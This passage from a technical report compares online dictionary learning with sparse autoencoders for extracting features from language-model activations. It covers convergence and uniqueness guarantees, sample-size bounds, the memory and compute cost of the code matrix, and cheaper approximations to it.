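For projected stochastic gradient descent, Lyu cites a rate of about n^(−1/2) for the expected loss, which is better than the n^(−1/4) proved for the online method, though it is measured slightly differently. For the average loss over past data, the online method has the better proven rate when recent data get enough weight. The reasons to prefer the online method over gradient descent are therefore its experimental results and its lack of a step size, since it has no better proven rate for new data.

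### Stationary points can be bad dictionaries

A dictionary can be stationary and still reconstruct nothing. For example, if the dictionary is all zeros, every code is zero, so the gradient −(x − Dα)α^T is zero too. If the version with a ridge term starts there, A and B stay at zero and the dictionary never changes, which is consistent with the theorem and its repaired assumptions.

Even a proof of convergence to a local minimum wouldn't exclude this case. If all atoms are very short, no activation has a correlation above λ with any of them, so all codes remain zero and the loss is flat around the zero dictionary. A sensible starting dictionary avoids this failure, but there may be many less obvious ones. Mairal and colleagues say that no algorithm in the literature is guaranteed to find the global optimum, but that stationary points have often been good enough for tasks such as image restoration.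 People can judge a restored image by looking at it, but there is no equally direct test of whether atoms are a model's features.

### Finding the same dictionary twice

Two runs can differ harmlessly, since reordering the atoms, or flipping the signs of an atom and its coefficients, doesn't change the loss. They may also find atoms that differ by more than order and sign, or find the same atoms but compute different codes.

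A classical condition guarantees unique codes for a fixed dictionary. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. Valentin and colleagues note that if an activation is an exact sum of s atoms and s < ½(1 + 1/μ), its sparse code is unique and standard algorithms find it. When K > d, K atoms in d dimensions can't all be perpendicular, and μ is at least √((K − d)/(d(K − 1))).

For d = 768 and K = 4,096 this minimum is about 0.033, so even an ideal dictionary guarantees unique codes only up to 15 active atoms, and the worked configuration uses 32. Real dictionaries are far from ideal, and one pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.95 reduces the guarantee to a single active atom. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a blunt instrument because it depends only on the worst pair, and they found that K-SVD produces highly coherent dictionaries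 by default.

Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough for stable codes. They construct a dictionary for which any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but uses different atoms on some of the data. They then give conditions under which two trained SAEs must nearly agree on both atoms and codes:

- Both reconstruct almost every activation with a small error.
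- For any two codes that occur, the atoms active in either one are close to perpendicular as a group.
- Atoms occur in varied combinations. For example, no two atoms always appear together.
- The coefficients within each combination vary in all directions.

The disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem is about SAEs, but its conditions concern the trained dictionary and its codes, so a similar argument could apply to the online method. However, the ℓ₁ penalty limits that argument because the error can't go to zero while λ stays fixed. Every active atom has a correlation of exactly λ or −λ with the residual, so the residual has length at least λ.

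In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, activations didn't satisfy the first condition well. On unit-length activations from Pythia-160M, the squared error was 0.15 to 0.18 for all four kinds of SAE, and the mean cosine between matched atoms from different runs was 0.80 to 0.87. On artificial data with randomly chosen atoms, their best model had an error of 0.001 and a cosine of 0.999.

They also added a penalty that pushes atoms that are active together closer to perpendicular. On Pythia-160M, the mean cosine between runs fell slightly, from 0.873 to 0.858. But when orthogonal matching pursuit computed the codes, the overlap between the runs' active atoms rose from 0.40 to 0.47. This supports their theoretical point that stable atoms and stable codes are partly separate properties. With the SAEs' own encoders, the overlap fell from 0.63 to 0.53.

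Agreement between runs is necessary for finding the model's true features, but it doesn't prove that a method has found them. Two runs can agree because the objective leads both to the same wrong answer.

### How many activations recovery needs

Recovering a true dictionary requires enough data, however much computation the algorithm uses. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, prove a lower bound on the error of any method. They assume that each activation is Dα plus Gaussian noise, that every set of s atoms is equally likely to be active, and that small groups of atoms are nearly perpendicular. The bound doesn't require the coefficients to be Gaussian, though Valentin and colleagues describe them that way.

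The proof turns estimation into a guessing game. It builds a large set of dictionaries that are well separated but produce similar data. A method with a small error could tell them apart, and information theory limits how well anyone can do that from N noisy samples. For large N and d, the bound is roughly

total squared error ≥ K² / (1,600 × SNR × N)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average squared length of Dα divided by that of the noise. To keep the total error fixed, N has to grow with K².

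The total error is the sum of the errors of all K atoms. The average error per atom is at least K / (1,600 × SNR × N), so keeping this bound fixed requires N to grow only in proportion to K. For most uses of a dictionary, the error per atom matters more than the total. Valentin and colleagues' warning that extra atoms need quadratically more data is too pessimistic if one cares about the typical atom.

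The bound is numerically weak at the sizes in use. With SNR = 1, 34 million atoms and 8 billion activations, it implies a total squared error of at least 90, which is only about 0.000003 per atom. Jung and colleagues say that their constants come partly from the proof technique and could be improved, so the bound is more informative about how the error scales than about its actual size.

The assumption that all atoms are equally common also matters. Under it, each atom appears in about Ns/K activations, and the bound per atom is equivalent to a noise level divided by that count. This suggests that the number of examples of a feature matters more than K itself.

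The sample sizes known to be sufficient are much larger than this lower bound. Jung and colleagues cite a result that, for noisy data and more atoms than dimensions, a number of samples proportional to K³d ensures that the ℓ₁ objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary. For K = 4,096 and d = 768, K³d is about 5 × 10¹³. The result doesn't show that an algorithm will reach this minimum. Methods based on clustering need only about K² log K samples, but their guarantee requires nearly perpendicular atoms and a vanishing fraction of active ones.

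Some algorithms have recovery guarantees. Lyu, Needell and Balzano mention an online method by Rambhatla and others that converges to the true dictionary and codes, and Valentin and colleagues cite similar results for alternating methods. These guarantees rely on strong assumptions about how the data are generated, and Valentin and colleagues say such assumptions typically fail in practice. None of the guarantees covers the method of Mairal and colleagues applied to activations.

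### What is proved for sparse autoencoders

The guarantees are no stronger for SAEs trained by gradient descent. The rates Lyu cites show that stochastic gradient descent approaches a stationary point when the loss is smooth enough. Those results don't cover Adam, which SAE training normally uses, and a ReLU encoder isn't smooth.

A top-k encoder departs further from the proof's assumptions. When a small change in W replaces one active atom with another, the reconstruction jumps. The training gradient treats the set of active atoms as fixed, so it omits the effect of these jumps. The online method also holds the codes fixed when it updates D, but for ℓ₁ codes this is exact to first order because the codes minimise the same loss.

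An SAE's stationary points also belong to a different optimization problem, because the encoder and the dictionary must be stationary together. At such a point, the dictionary is fitted to the codes that the encoder produces, but these may not be the best codes for that dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues' theorem shows that two SAEs agree if they meet its conditions, but not that training produces SAEs that meet them. On Pythia-160M, the encoder with the lowest reconstruction error also had the lowest agreement between runs. Jung and colleagues' lower bound covers every way of estimating a dictionary, so it applies directly to SAEs whenever its assumptions about the data hold.

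## Memory and computing cost as the dictionary grows

The online method keeps three matrices between updates. The code matrix A holds K² numbers, and the cross matrix B and the dictionary D hold dK numbers each. At four bytes a number, the total is

8dK + 4K² bytes

The size of the matrices doesn't depend on the number of activations, so they take up the same space after a billion tokens as after a thousand.

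For the typical image problem of Mairal and colleagues, with d = 100, K = 200 and 100,000 patches, the three matrices take 320 KB and the patches take 40 MB. At the sizes people now use for language models, the K² term accounts for most of the matrices' memory.

### Storing the code matrix

A is symmetric, so only the K(K + 1)/2 entries on and above the diagonal need to be stored. Using two bytes per entry instead of four halves the memory again.

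| Atoms, K | All of A, 4 bytes | Half of A, 4 bytes | Half of A, 2 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 67 MB | 34 MB | 17 MB |
| 16,384 | 1.07 GB | 0.54 GB | 0.27 GB |
| 131,072 | 69 GB | 34 GB | 17 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 4.4 TB | 2.2 TB | 1.1 TB |
| 16,777,216 | 1.1 PB | 0.56 PB | 0.28 PB |
| 33,554,432 | 4.5 PB | 2.3 PB | 1.1 PB |

Both savings together cut the memory for A to a quarter. Because A grows with the square of the number of atoms, this only makes room for twice as many atoms. With d = 2,304 and 34 million atoms, B and D together take 0.6 TB, while A takes over 7,000 times as much.

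Two-byte numbers are also risky for a running sum. The common two-byte format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so a sum that grows by 1 at a time stops growing at 256. The worked configuration for GPT-2 Small would have the same problem. By the end of that run, the newest batch makes up about 0.09% of the weighted total, and bfloat16 rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2%. The entries for atoms active in every batch would therefore stop changing long before the run finished. Rounding up or down at random avoids this but adds noise. Four-byte numbers have 24 significant binary digits and don't have this problem at the run lengths considered here.

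Precomputing the Gram matrix greatly reduces the computation LARS needs on a batch, but it adds another K² numbers to memory. Because A and the Gram matrix are both symmetric, one K-by-K array could hold a triangle of each, with one of the diagonals stored separately. Ordinary matrix routines work on full matrices, though, so most implementations will need 8K² bytes for the two.

### Comparison with an SAE trained with Adam

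An SAE has two d-by-K matrices, the encoder and the decoder, so it has 2dK parameters, ignoring the offsets. Training with Adam stores four numbers for each parameter: the weight, its gradient, and the running averages of the gradient and of its square. That comes to 8dK numbers, or 32dK bytes at four bytes each.

This is more than the online method needs for a small dictionary. The online method has no encoder, no stored gradients and no moments. Setting the two totals equal gives

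8dK + 4K² = 32dK, so K = 6d

Without the Gram matrix, the ratio of the online method's memory to the SAE's is 1/4 + K/(8d), which is always above 1/4 and grows without limit as K/d increases. The online method therefore uses less memory than the SAE below six atoms per dimension, and more above it. Storing the Gram matrix as well changes the 4K² term to 8K² and lowers the crossover to K = 3d.

For Gemma-2-2B, where d = 2,304, the crossovers are at 13,824 and 6,912 atoms.

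| Atoms, K | SAE with Adam | Online method | Online method with Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.30 GB | 0.14 GB | 0.21 GB |
| 16,384 | 1.2 GB | 1.4 GB | 2.4 GB |
| 131,072 | 9.7 GB | 71 GB | 140 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 77 GB | 4.4 TB | 8.8 TB |

A GPU with 80 GB of memory could therefore hold an SAE of about 1.1 million atoms, but an online dictionary of only about 139,000, or 99,000 if it also stores the Gram matrix. These figures don't include memory for the batch. Both methods compute K inner products for every activation in a batch, and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that these inner products took up much of the memory in its SAE training. Either method can process a batch in smaller pieces, so this memory use doesn't favour one over the other.

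The crossover rises with model width. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) lists widths of 2,560 for Qwen 3-4B and 4,096 for Llama 3.1-8B, which put their crossovers at 15,360 and 24,576 atoms. For GPT-2 Small, with d = 768, the crossover is at 4,608 atoms. The worked configuration has 4,096 atoms, just under that crossover but over the limit of 2,304 that applies when the Gram matrix is stored.

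The crossover depends on how the SAE is trained. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) set Adam's β₁ to zero when training *Gemma Scope*, a large set of open SAEs from Google DeepMind. The running average of the gradient then equals the current gradient and needs no separate copy. This cuts the SAE's memory to 24dK bytes and lowers the crossover to 4d, or 2d with the Gram matrix. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same setting. Gao and colleagues instead kept a moving average of the weights, which adds a copy and raises the crossover to 8d, or 4d with the Gram matrix.

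This matters little in practice because most published SAEs have dictionaries much larger than all of these crossover sizes. The smallest dictionaries in Gemma Scope have about 16,400 atoms, seven times the width of the 2B model.

### The arithmetic in a sweep

To update atom j, the online method computes the product D a_j, which takes dK multiplications. A sweep over all K atoms therefore takes about dK² multiplications if A is dense. The next section covers the savings when most of A's entries are zero. Adding a batch's codes to A and B takes much less computation, since each activation changes only s² entries of A and ds entries of B.

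Weighting the old statistics shrinks every entry of A by the factor β_t. One can store this factor as a single separate number and divide new contributions by it, which avoids another pass over A.

An SAE step on a batch of b activations takes six matrix products of bdK multiply-adds each. The forward pass uses one for the encoder and one for the decoder, and the gradients use four. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU kernels that skip the zeros in the codes. In the limit of very sparse codes, only the encoder's forward product needs computing in full, so the step takes about bdK multiply-adds instead of 6bdK.

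A sweep therefore takes K/(6b) times as much computation as an ordinary SAE step, and K/b times as much as one with the sparse code, whatever the width d. Lieberum and colleagues report that an SAE with 131,072 atoms took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight TPUv3 chips, at about half of the chips' peak speed. If a sweep ran equally efficiently on the same chips, it would take about 240 milliseconds, and computing the Gram matrix would add about the same amount of time.

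A direct implementation would be much slower than that. It updates the atoms one at a time, and each update reads the whole dictionary but does only one multiplication per number read. With K = 131,072 and d = 2,304, D takes 1.2 GB, so a sweep over all the atoms would read about 158 TB. At 2 TB per second, each batch would take 79 seconds.

Updating the atoms in blocks of, say, 256 solves this without changing the result:

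1. Compute the product of D with all 256 columns of A in the block, as one matrix multiplication.
2. Update the block's atoms in order. After each one, correct the products for the atoms that follow in the block, using the change in the atom and the relevant entries of A.
3. Move on to the next block with the new dictionary.

The corrections add only about 128dK multiplications per sweep, 0.1% of the total at this size. The rest is ordinary matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well. The arithmetic can also be split across many machines by dividing A between them by columns. After each block, one machine must send the changed atoms to the others, and all of them then correct their own products at the same time.

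### Spreading the cost over a batch

The sweep and the Gram matrix each take dK² multiplications per batch, so the cost per activation falls as the batch grows. It is convenient to measure this cost in passes through an SAE encoder, which take dK multiplications each. Using the cost of LARS from the section on solvers, each activation then costs

2K/b + 1 + s²/d passes

One K/b term is for the sweep, the other is for the Gram matrix, and the rest is for computing the code. The table gives the total for d = 2,304 and 40 active atoms. On the same scale, an ordinary SAE step takes 6, and an SAE step with sparse code takes a little over 1.

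| Atoms, K | Batches of 4,096 | Batches of 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 16,384 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 131,072 | 66 | 3.7 |
| 1,048,576 | 297 | 18 |

(In the entry for a million atoms and batches of 4,096, LARS runs without the Gram matrix, because precomputing it would cost more than it saves.)

The online method needs fewer multiplications than an ordinary SAE step up to about 8,800 atoms with batches of 4,096, and up to about 282,000 atoms with batches of 131,072. The larger batch size is realistic for SAEs, since Gao and colleagues used it for most of their experiments. LARS makes poor use of a GPU, so the online method would be slower than the multiplication counts in the table suggest.

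Larger batches mean fewer dictionary updates. With batches of 131,072, the worked configuration would make only 381 updates instead of about 12,200. Gao and colleagues found that batch size made little difference to the final loss of their SAEs on GPT-2 Small, provided they set the other hyperparameters appropriately. It isn't clear that this carries over to the online method, which has no learning rate to raise when updates become rarer. The largest batch that Mairal and colleagues tried had only 1,024 patches. But each update in the online method uses the statistics of all earlier batches, so the method may need fewer updates.

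If b grows in proportion to K, the computation per activation, measured in encoder passes, stays constant. For a dictionary of 16.8 million atoms, limiting the sweep to one encoder pass per activation would take batches of 16.8 million activations. A run of 40 billion tokens would then contain about 2,400 updates, which is few but not unreasonably so. Memory is the harder limit, because reducing or increasing the batch size doesn't shrink A.

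### How large current dictionaries are

The largest dictionary in the published work discussed here has 33,554,432 atoms. Templeton and colleagues trained it on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million atoms on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, and split it 512 ways across their hardware.

The largest dictionaries in the open releases have about a million atoms. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 atoms on Gemma 2, using 4 billion tokens for the smallest size, 16 billion for the largest and 8 billion for those in between. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its largest SAEs, all trained on the residual stream, also have about a million atoms.

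The 2026 studies that state their dictionary sizes used smaller dictionaries. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of up to about 128,000 atoms on Llama-3.1-8B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses at most 65,000 atoms per dictionary. Larger dictionaries may well exist. The interpretability company Goodfire has trained an SAE on the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking, but Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* doesn't give the number of atoms.

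| Source | Model | Atoms in the largest dictionary | A at 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 4.5 PB |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | about 1.1 PB |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 1 million | 4.4 TB |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 1 million | 4.4 TB |
| Koriagin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | 69 GB |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen3 | 65,000 | 17 GB |

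With 80 GB per GPU, A alone would fill 55 GPUs for a dictionary of a million atoms, about 14,000 for the GPT-4 dictionary and about 56,000 for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. A well-funded laboratory could run the plain method with a million atoms if it had a strong reason to, but not at the two larger sizes.

The number of atoms in use can be much lower than K. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, about 65% of the atoms were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The rows and columns of A for atoms that are never active contain only zeros and need no storage. Storing only the entries for the other 12 million atoms would shrink A from 4.5 PB to about 0.55 PB, still far too much. This saving also can't be relied on, since better training leaves fewer atoms unused. Gao and colleagues had only 7% unused in their 16-million-atom dictionary.

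The "millions" in the title of the Qwen3 paper are spread over many separate SAEs, as are the more than 30 million atoms of Gemma Scope's main release. Each dictionary has its own A, whose size grows with the square of the number of atoms in that dictionary. A single dictionary of 30 million atoms would need 3.6 PB for A. Splitting the same atoms into dictionaries of 65,536 would require about 8 TB in total, and only 17 GB at a time if the dictionaries were trained one after another. The online method could therefore handle a collection of small dictionaries for different layers, even though it can't handle a single dictionary with the same number of atoms.

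### The claim that classical methods can't handle enough tokens

Nelson and colleagues write that dictionary learning requires specialised optimisation methods that "fail to scale to the million- or billion-token regime" needed for modern models, and they cite the 2009 paper on online dictionary learning as an example. They contrast this with SAEs, which can train while the language model is still producing activations.

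The online method's memory use doesn't depend on the number of tokens, and its computation grows in proportion to that number, as it does for an SAE. In the worked configuration for GPT-2 Small, the matrices take 92 MB, or 159 MB with the Gram matrix, however long the run. Processing each activation takes about as much computation as 4.3 encoder passes, so a billion tokens take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. At a trillion multiplications per second, which is slow for a current GPU, that is a little under four hours. This estimate only counts operations, and a real run might take several times longer, but the method is still practical at a billion tokens.

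The criticism applies better to batch methods, though it would also apply to the online method if it were about the number of atoms. Templeton and colleagues note that the computing cost of an SAE scales with the number of training steps times the number of atoms. For the online method at a fixed batch size, the cost of the sweeps scales with the number of steps times the square of the number of atoms.

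Storing the activations takes additional space, which does grow with the number of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 TiB for 8 billion activations from a single site in Gemma 2 9B. Goodfire needed about 33 TB, after compression, for 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. Google DeepMind (2025) puts the data stored for the whole of Gemma Scope 2 at about 110 petabytes. Neither method requires storing activations, however. Lieberum and colleagues did so because they wanted to train many SAEs on the same data, and they calculated that keeping it for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again. The same reasoning would apply to training several online dictionaries with different values of λ.

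A larger dictionary needs more data, so the number of tokens depends on the number of atoms. Koriagin and colleagues measured this for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. They fixed the total number of training tokens, replayed smaller sets of distinct activations to reach that total, and looked for the smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance. With 1.28 billion training tokens, about 16,000 atoms needed 20 million distinct activations, and each doubling of the dictionary doubled the requirement, up to 160 million for about 128,000 atoms. That is roughly 1,200 distinct activations per atom.

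Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens their SAEs needed to converge grew more slowly, as about K^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and K^0.65 for GPT-4. They point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens per atom would approach zero.

Both findings make the K² term worse. If the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to K, then at a fixed batch size the total arithmetic grows as K² for an SAE and as K³ for the sweeps. With Gao and colleagues' exponent for GPT-4, these powers become 1.65 and 2.65, so doubling the dictionary would multiply the SAE's total by about 3.1 and the sweeps' total by about 6.3.

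For a large enough dictionary, A takes up more space than the activations it summarizes. At the 1,200 distinct activations per atom from the same measurements, the activations take up about 4d × 1,200K bytes and A takes up 4K² bytes, so A is larger once K exceeds about 1,200 times d. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happens at around 5 million atoms. Koriagin and colleagues tested much smaller dictionaries, so the exact figure is uncertain, but for a dictionary the size of Claude 3 Sonnet's, keeping every activation would probably take less space than keeping A.

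## Ways to avoid storing the full code matrix

To update an atom, the online method uses that atom's column of A to subtract what the other atoms already explain. With 1,048,576 atoms, the full matrix takes 4.4 TB, while B and D together take 19 GB at the width of Gemma-2-2B. The smaller versions of A keep only part of the information used in the subtraction.

| Option | Numbers stored in place of A | Size at 1,048,576 atoms | Convergence guarantee |
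|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries only | Depends on the data | Roughly 0.65 TB (estimate below) | Unchanged |
| Diagonal only | K | 4 MB | Lost, but shorter steps can restore it |
| Blocks of m = 1,024 atoms | Km | 4.3 GB | Lost, but shorter steps can restore it |
| Current batch of b = 4,096 | b² | 67 MB | Lost |
| Subsampled coordinates | K² | 4.4 TB | Kept if the data set is finite and repeats |

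### Storing only the non-zero entries

An activation with s active atoms changes only s² entries of A. A sparse format stores only the entries that have ever been non-zero, with their positions. This doesn't change the matrix's values, so the update and its guarantee stay the same. Updating an atom involves only the atoms that have been active with it, so a sweep takes d multiplications for each non-zero entry rather than for all K² entries.

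The memory saved depends on how many different pairs occur. With s = 50, a billion activations could make up to 2.5 trillion updates to entries of A, which has only 1.1 trillion entries at a million atoms. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) derives that a given pair is active together with probability s(s − 1)/(K(K − 1)) when every set of s atoms is equally likely. At these sizes, each pair would occur about 2.2 times on average in a billion activations, leaving about 89% of the entries non-zero. A sparse format would then use more memory than storing half of the symmetric matrix, because each entry needs about four bytes for its position as well as four for its value. It saves memory only if fewer than half of the entries are non-zero.

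Real atoms differ greatly in frequency, which leaves more of the matrix's entries at zero. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i and atoms are active independently, about 15% of the entries would be non-zero after a billion activations, and half of the matrix would take about 0.65 TB instead of 2.2 TB. With batches of 4,096, a sweep would need as much compute as about 38 encoder passes per activation instead of 256, although GPUs handle irregular sparse matrices less efficiently.

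Atoms do not activate independently. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts how often pairs of atoms were active together at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The median count was 3, the mean 179 and the standard deviation 5,850. If all pairs had been equally likely, the standard deviation would have been about 13. The less common half of the pairs accounted for under 1% of joint activations. Each pair joins an atom from an SAE on an MLP's input to one from an SAE on its output, so the counts are only indirect evidence about pairs within one dictionary, but they suggest that a small share of pairs accounts for most joint activity.

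A few very common atoms will fill their rows of A. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls an atom dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. If an average of 50 atoms are active per token, at most 500 can be dense. Their rows would hold at most 0.05% of the entries in a million-atom matrix, so they are not a serious problem for memory.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* measures how concentrated joint activity is by the effective rank of A, which is the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. A low value means that a few combinations of atoms dominate. Effective rank doesn't indicate whether sparse storage will work. A diagonal matrix with equal entries has the highest possible effective rank but only K non-zero entries, while a matrix of ones has an effective rank of 1 and no zeros.

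Sparse storage becomes more useful as dictionaries grow. If training needs about 1,200 activations per atom, as Koriagin and colleagues' measurements suggest, it touches at most 1,200Ks² entries. With s = 50 this is 3 million entries per atom, so the bound falls below K² once K exceeds 3 million. For 34 million atoms the bound is about 400 TB, which is still too much for most purposes but less than the 2.3 PB needed to store half of the full matrix.

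Deleting small entries saves more memory, but it changes the objective. It can also give A a negative eigenvalue, which makes the surrogate non-convex. For example, if three atoms have diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, all the eigenvalues are positive, but deleting the 0.3 makes the smallest one −0.13. Adding the absolute value of each deleted entry to the two diagonal entries for that pair prevents negative eigenvalues. The surrogate is still an upper bound on the loss after this change, but it is no longer tight, so the convergence proof doesn't apply.

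### Keeping only the diagonal

With only the diagonal of A, the column update becomes

u_j = b_j / A[j,j]

This formula no longer subtracts what the other atoms explain. Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three activations have the exact codes (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then

A = B = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

If the dictionary is already correct, the full update doesn't change it. The diagonal update adds half of each atom to the other, giving (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). With the code (1, 1), these atoms reconstruct the activation (1, 1) as (1.5, 1.5), which is 50% too large. Rescaling both atoms to length one reduces the excess to 34%.

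A better approach uses the diagonal only to set the step size and computes the gradient from the actual residuals. This leaves the correct dictionary unchanged, but atoms that are active together can still overshoot. Suppose both atoms in the example need to move by the same small vector v. The residuals on the three activations are then 2v, v and v. Each atom is active on the first activation and one other, so its gradient adds up to 3v. Dividing by the diagonal entry, 2, gives a step of 1.5v, so both atoms overshoot by 0.5v. In a full sweep, the first atom also moves by 1.5v, but the second atom's step is computed after that move and is only 0.75v.

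The overshoot gets worse with more atoms. If m atoms have equal diagonal entries and every off-diagonal entry is half as large, each simultaneous step multiplies their shared error by −(m − 1)/2. With three atoms, the error changes sign at every step and never shrinks, and with four or more it grows until the length limit stops it.

The danger is much smaller if the diagonal is accumulated over the whole stream and the gradient comes from only the newest activation, because the steps then shrink roughly like 1/t. *Multi-task Dictionary Learning based Convolutional Neural Network for Computer aided Diagnosis* (2017) uses this approach on patches of medical images. Its method updates only the atoms active in the current patch and divides each atom's step by its accumulated diagonal entry. This takes about ds multiplications per patch but doesn't use gradient information from earlier patches.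 *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), a study of the language model BERT, also takes one diagonally scaled step per mini-batch.

It is possible to prevent overshooting and still store only one number per atom in place of A. For each activation, let h_j = |α_j| × ‖α‖₁, and keep two running sums:

- c_j adds up h_j
- q_j adds up h_j d_j + α_j(x − Dα), using the dictionary at the time the activation arrived

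The update sets d_j to q_j / c_j, then scales it down to length one if it is longer than that. The vectors q_j replace B and take the same space. In the example, c_j is 3 for both atoms, so each moves by v.

This works because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If each atom j moves by a vector δ_j, the reconstruction of an activation moves by Σα_jδ_j, whose squared length is at most Σh_j‖δ_j‖². The c_j therefore never underestimate the curvature, so the surrogate is an upper bound on the loss and equals it at the current dictionary, as Mairal's 2013 framework requires. His convergence result should carry over under assumptions like those of the original proof, including that every atom stays in use.

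This version learns more slowly. If s active atoms have similar coefficients, c_j is about s times A[j,j], so the steps are about s times shorter. The sums also include outdated gradients, as Adam's running averages do. None of the studies discussed here has tested this version.

### Keeping blocks of atoms

A compromise is to divide the atoms into blocks of m and store only the entries of A within each block. The column update becomes

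u_j = (b_j − Σ A[i,j] dᵢ) / A[j,j]

where the sum covers only the other atoms in the same block. This takes Km numbers and about dKm multiplications per sweep. For 34 million atoms in blocks of 1,024, that is 137 GB instead of 4.5 PB.

Atoms in the same block now correct for one another, but pairs in different blocks still have the same problem as in the diagonal version, so the result depends on how the atoms are grouped. If 50 of a million atoms are active and the blocks are random, an active atom shares its block with only 0.05 other active atoms on average, which makes random blocks hardly better than the diagonal.

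Good blocks would contain atoms that are often active together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the ideal case with a graph, not measured from a language model, in which features form tight groups with few links between them. In the paper's artificial data, SAE training clearly recovered features only when they occurred together less often than some threshold. Atoms in a tight group may therefore need the full column update most.

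One could find the groups by counting which pairs of atoms are active on the same token in a sample. A million tokens with 50 active atoms each contain at most 1.2 billion pairs, which take about 10 GB. An atom that is active on one token in 100,000 would appear only about ten times, so its group would be uncertain. If it later moves to another block, its entries there start from zero. Dense atoms don't fit into any single block, but storing 500 of their complete rows takes only 2.1 GB at a million atoms.

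The remaining error between blocks can be handled in the same way as for the diagonal. Write α_g for the part of the code that belongs to block g, D_g for that block's atoms, and n for the number of blocks with an active atom. For each activation, one adds

- nα_gα_g^T to the block's part of A
- (x − Dα)α_g^T + nD_gα_gα_g^T to the block's columns of B

With a single block, n is 1 and these are the original updates. With more blocks, the factor n makes the surrogate an upper bound again but shortens the steps by up to a factor of n. Good grouping helps because it preserves more of A and keeps n small.

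### Using only the current batch

If the matrix only has to describe the current batch, there is no need to build it. Let Z be the K-by-b matrix whose columns are the batch's codes, and let R be the d-by-b matrix of residuals. The ordinary decoder gradient is −RZ^T/b. To correct it for curvature, one multiplies it on the right by the inverse of

ZZ^T/b + εI

This is the batch average of αα^T plus a small positive number ε on the diagonal. The matrix is K by K, but ZZ^T has rank at most b. In every direction outside the span of the batch's codes, the matrix just multiplies by ε. The Woodbury identity uses this to replace the large inverse with a b-by-b one:

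(ZZ^T/b + εI)⁻¹ = (1/ε) [ I − Z(Z^TZ + bεI)⁻¹Z^T ]

Multiplying the gradient by this and simplifying, the dictionary moves in the direction

R(Z^TZ + bεI)⁻¹Z^T

This is the ordinary gradient step, except that it first multiplies the residuals by the inverse of a matrix of similarities between the codes of different activations. With batches of 4,096, d = 2,304 and a million atoms, the extra arithmetic is under 1% of one encoder pass over the batch.

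The correction also stops atoms from overshooting within the batch. Suppose the batch is a single activation with code (1, 1) and residual r, and ε = 0.1. Then Z^TZ = 2, and each atom moves by r/2.1, so together they remove 95% of the residual. If the update used only the diagonal, each atom would move by r/1.1, and together they would subtract 182% of the residual.

A full step in this direction gives the dictionary that minimises the batch's reconstruction error plus a penalty for moving away from the old dictionary. ε sets the strength of this penalty and matters most for rare atoms. If an atom is active on only one example in the batch, with coefficient α, and no other atom is active there, it moves by αr/(α² + bε), where r is the example's residual and b is the batch size. The atom fits that example almost exactly when ε is tiny, but takes an ordinary gradient step divided by ε when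 ε is large. The transition occurs around bε = α², which is an ε of about 0.00024 for α = 1 and a batch of 4,096.

This method discards the history that distinguishes the online method, so an atom that is absent from the batch doesn't change. One could keep the codes and residuals of several recent batches, but the residuals would become outdated, and the small matrix grows with the square of the number of activations, taking 1.07 GB for 16,384 activations.

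The surrogate's convergence guarantee no longer holds. The same batch supplies both the gradient and the matrix, so the average step can be non-zero at a dictionary where the average gradient is zero. Taking the matrix from an earlier batch removes this bias. The learning rate must also shrink over time, or the dictionary will keep shifting with each new batch.

Picozzi used this correction in the Pythia-410M experiment with artificial features described earlier. The SAEs were top-k with ordinary learned encoders, and only the decoder update changed. The Woodbury result matched the explicit inverse to within 7 × 10⁻¹³.

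| Average over three paired seeds | Ordinary decoder update | Corrected update |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.535 | 0.622 |
| Atoms active at least once | 21.8% | 62.3% |

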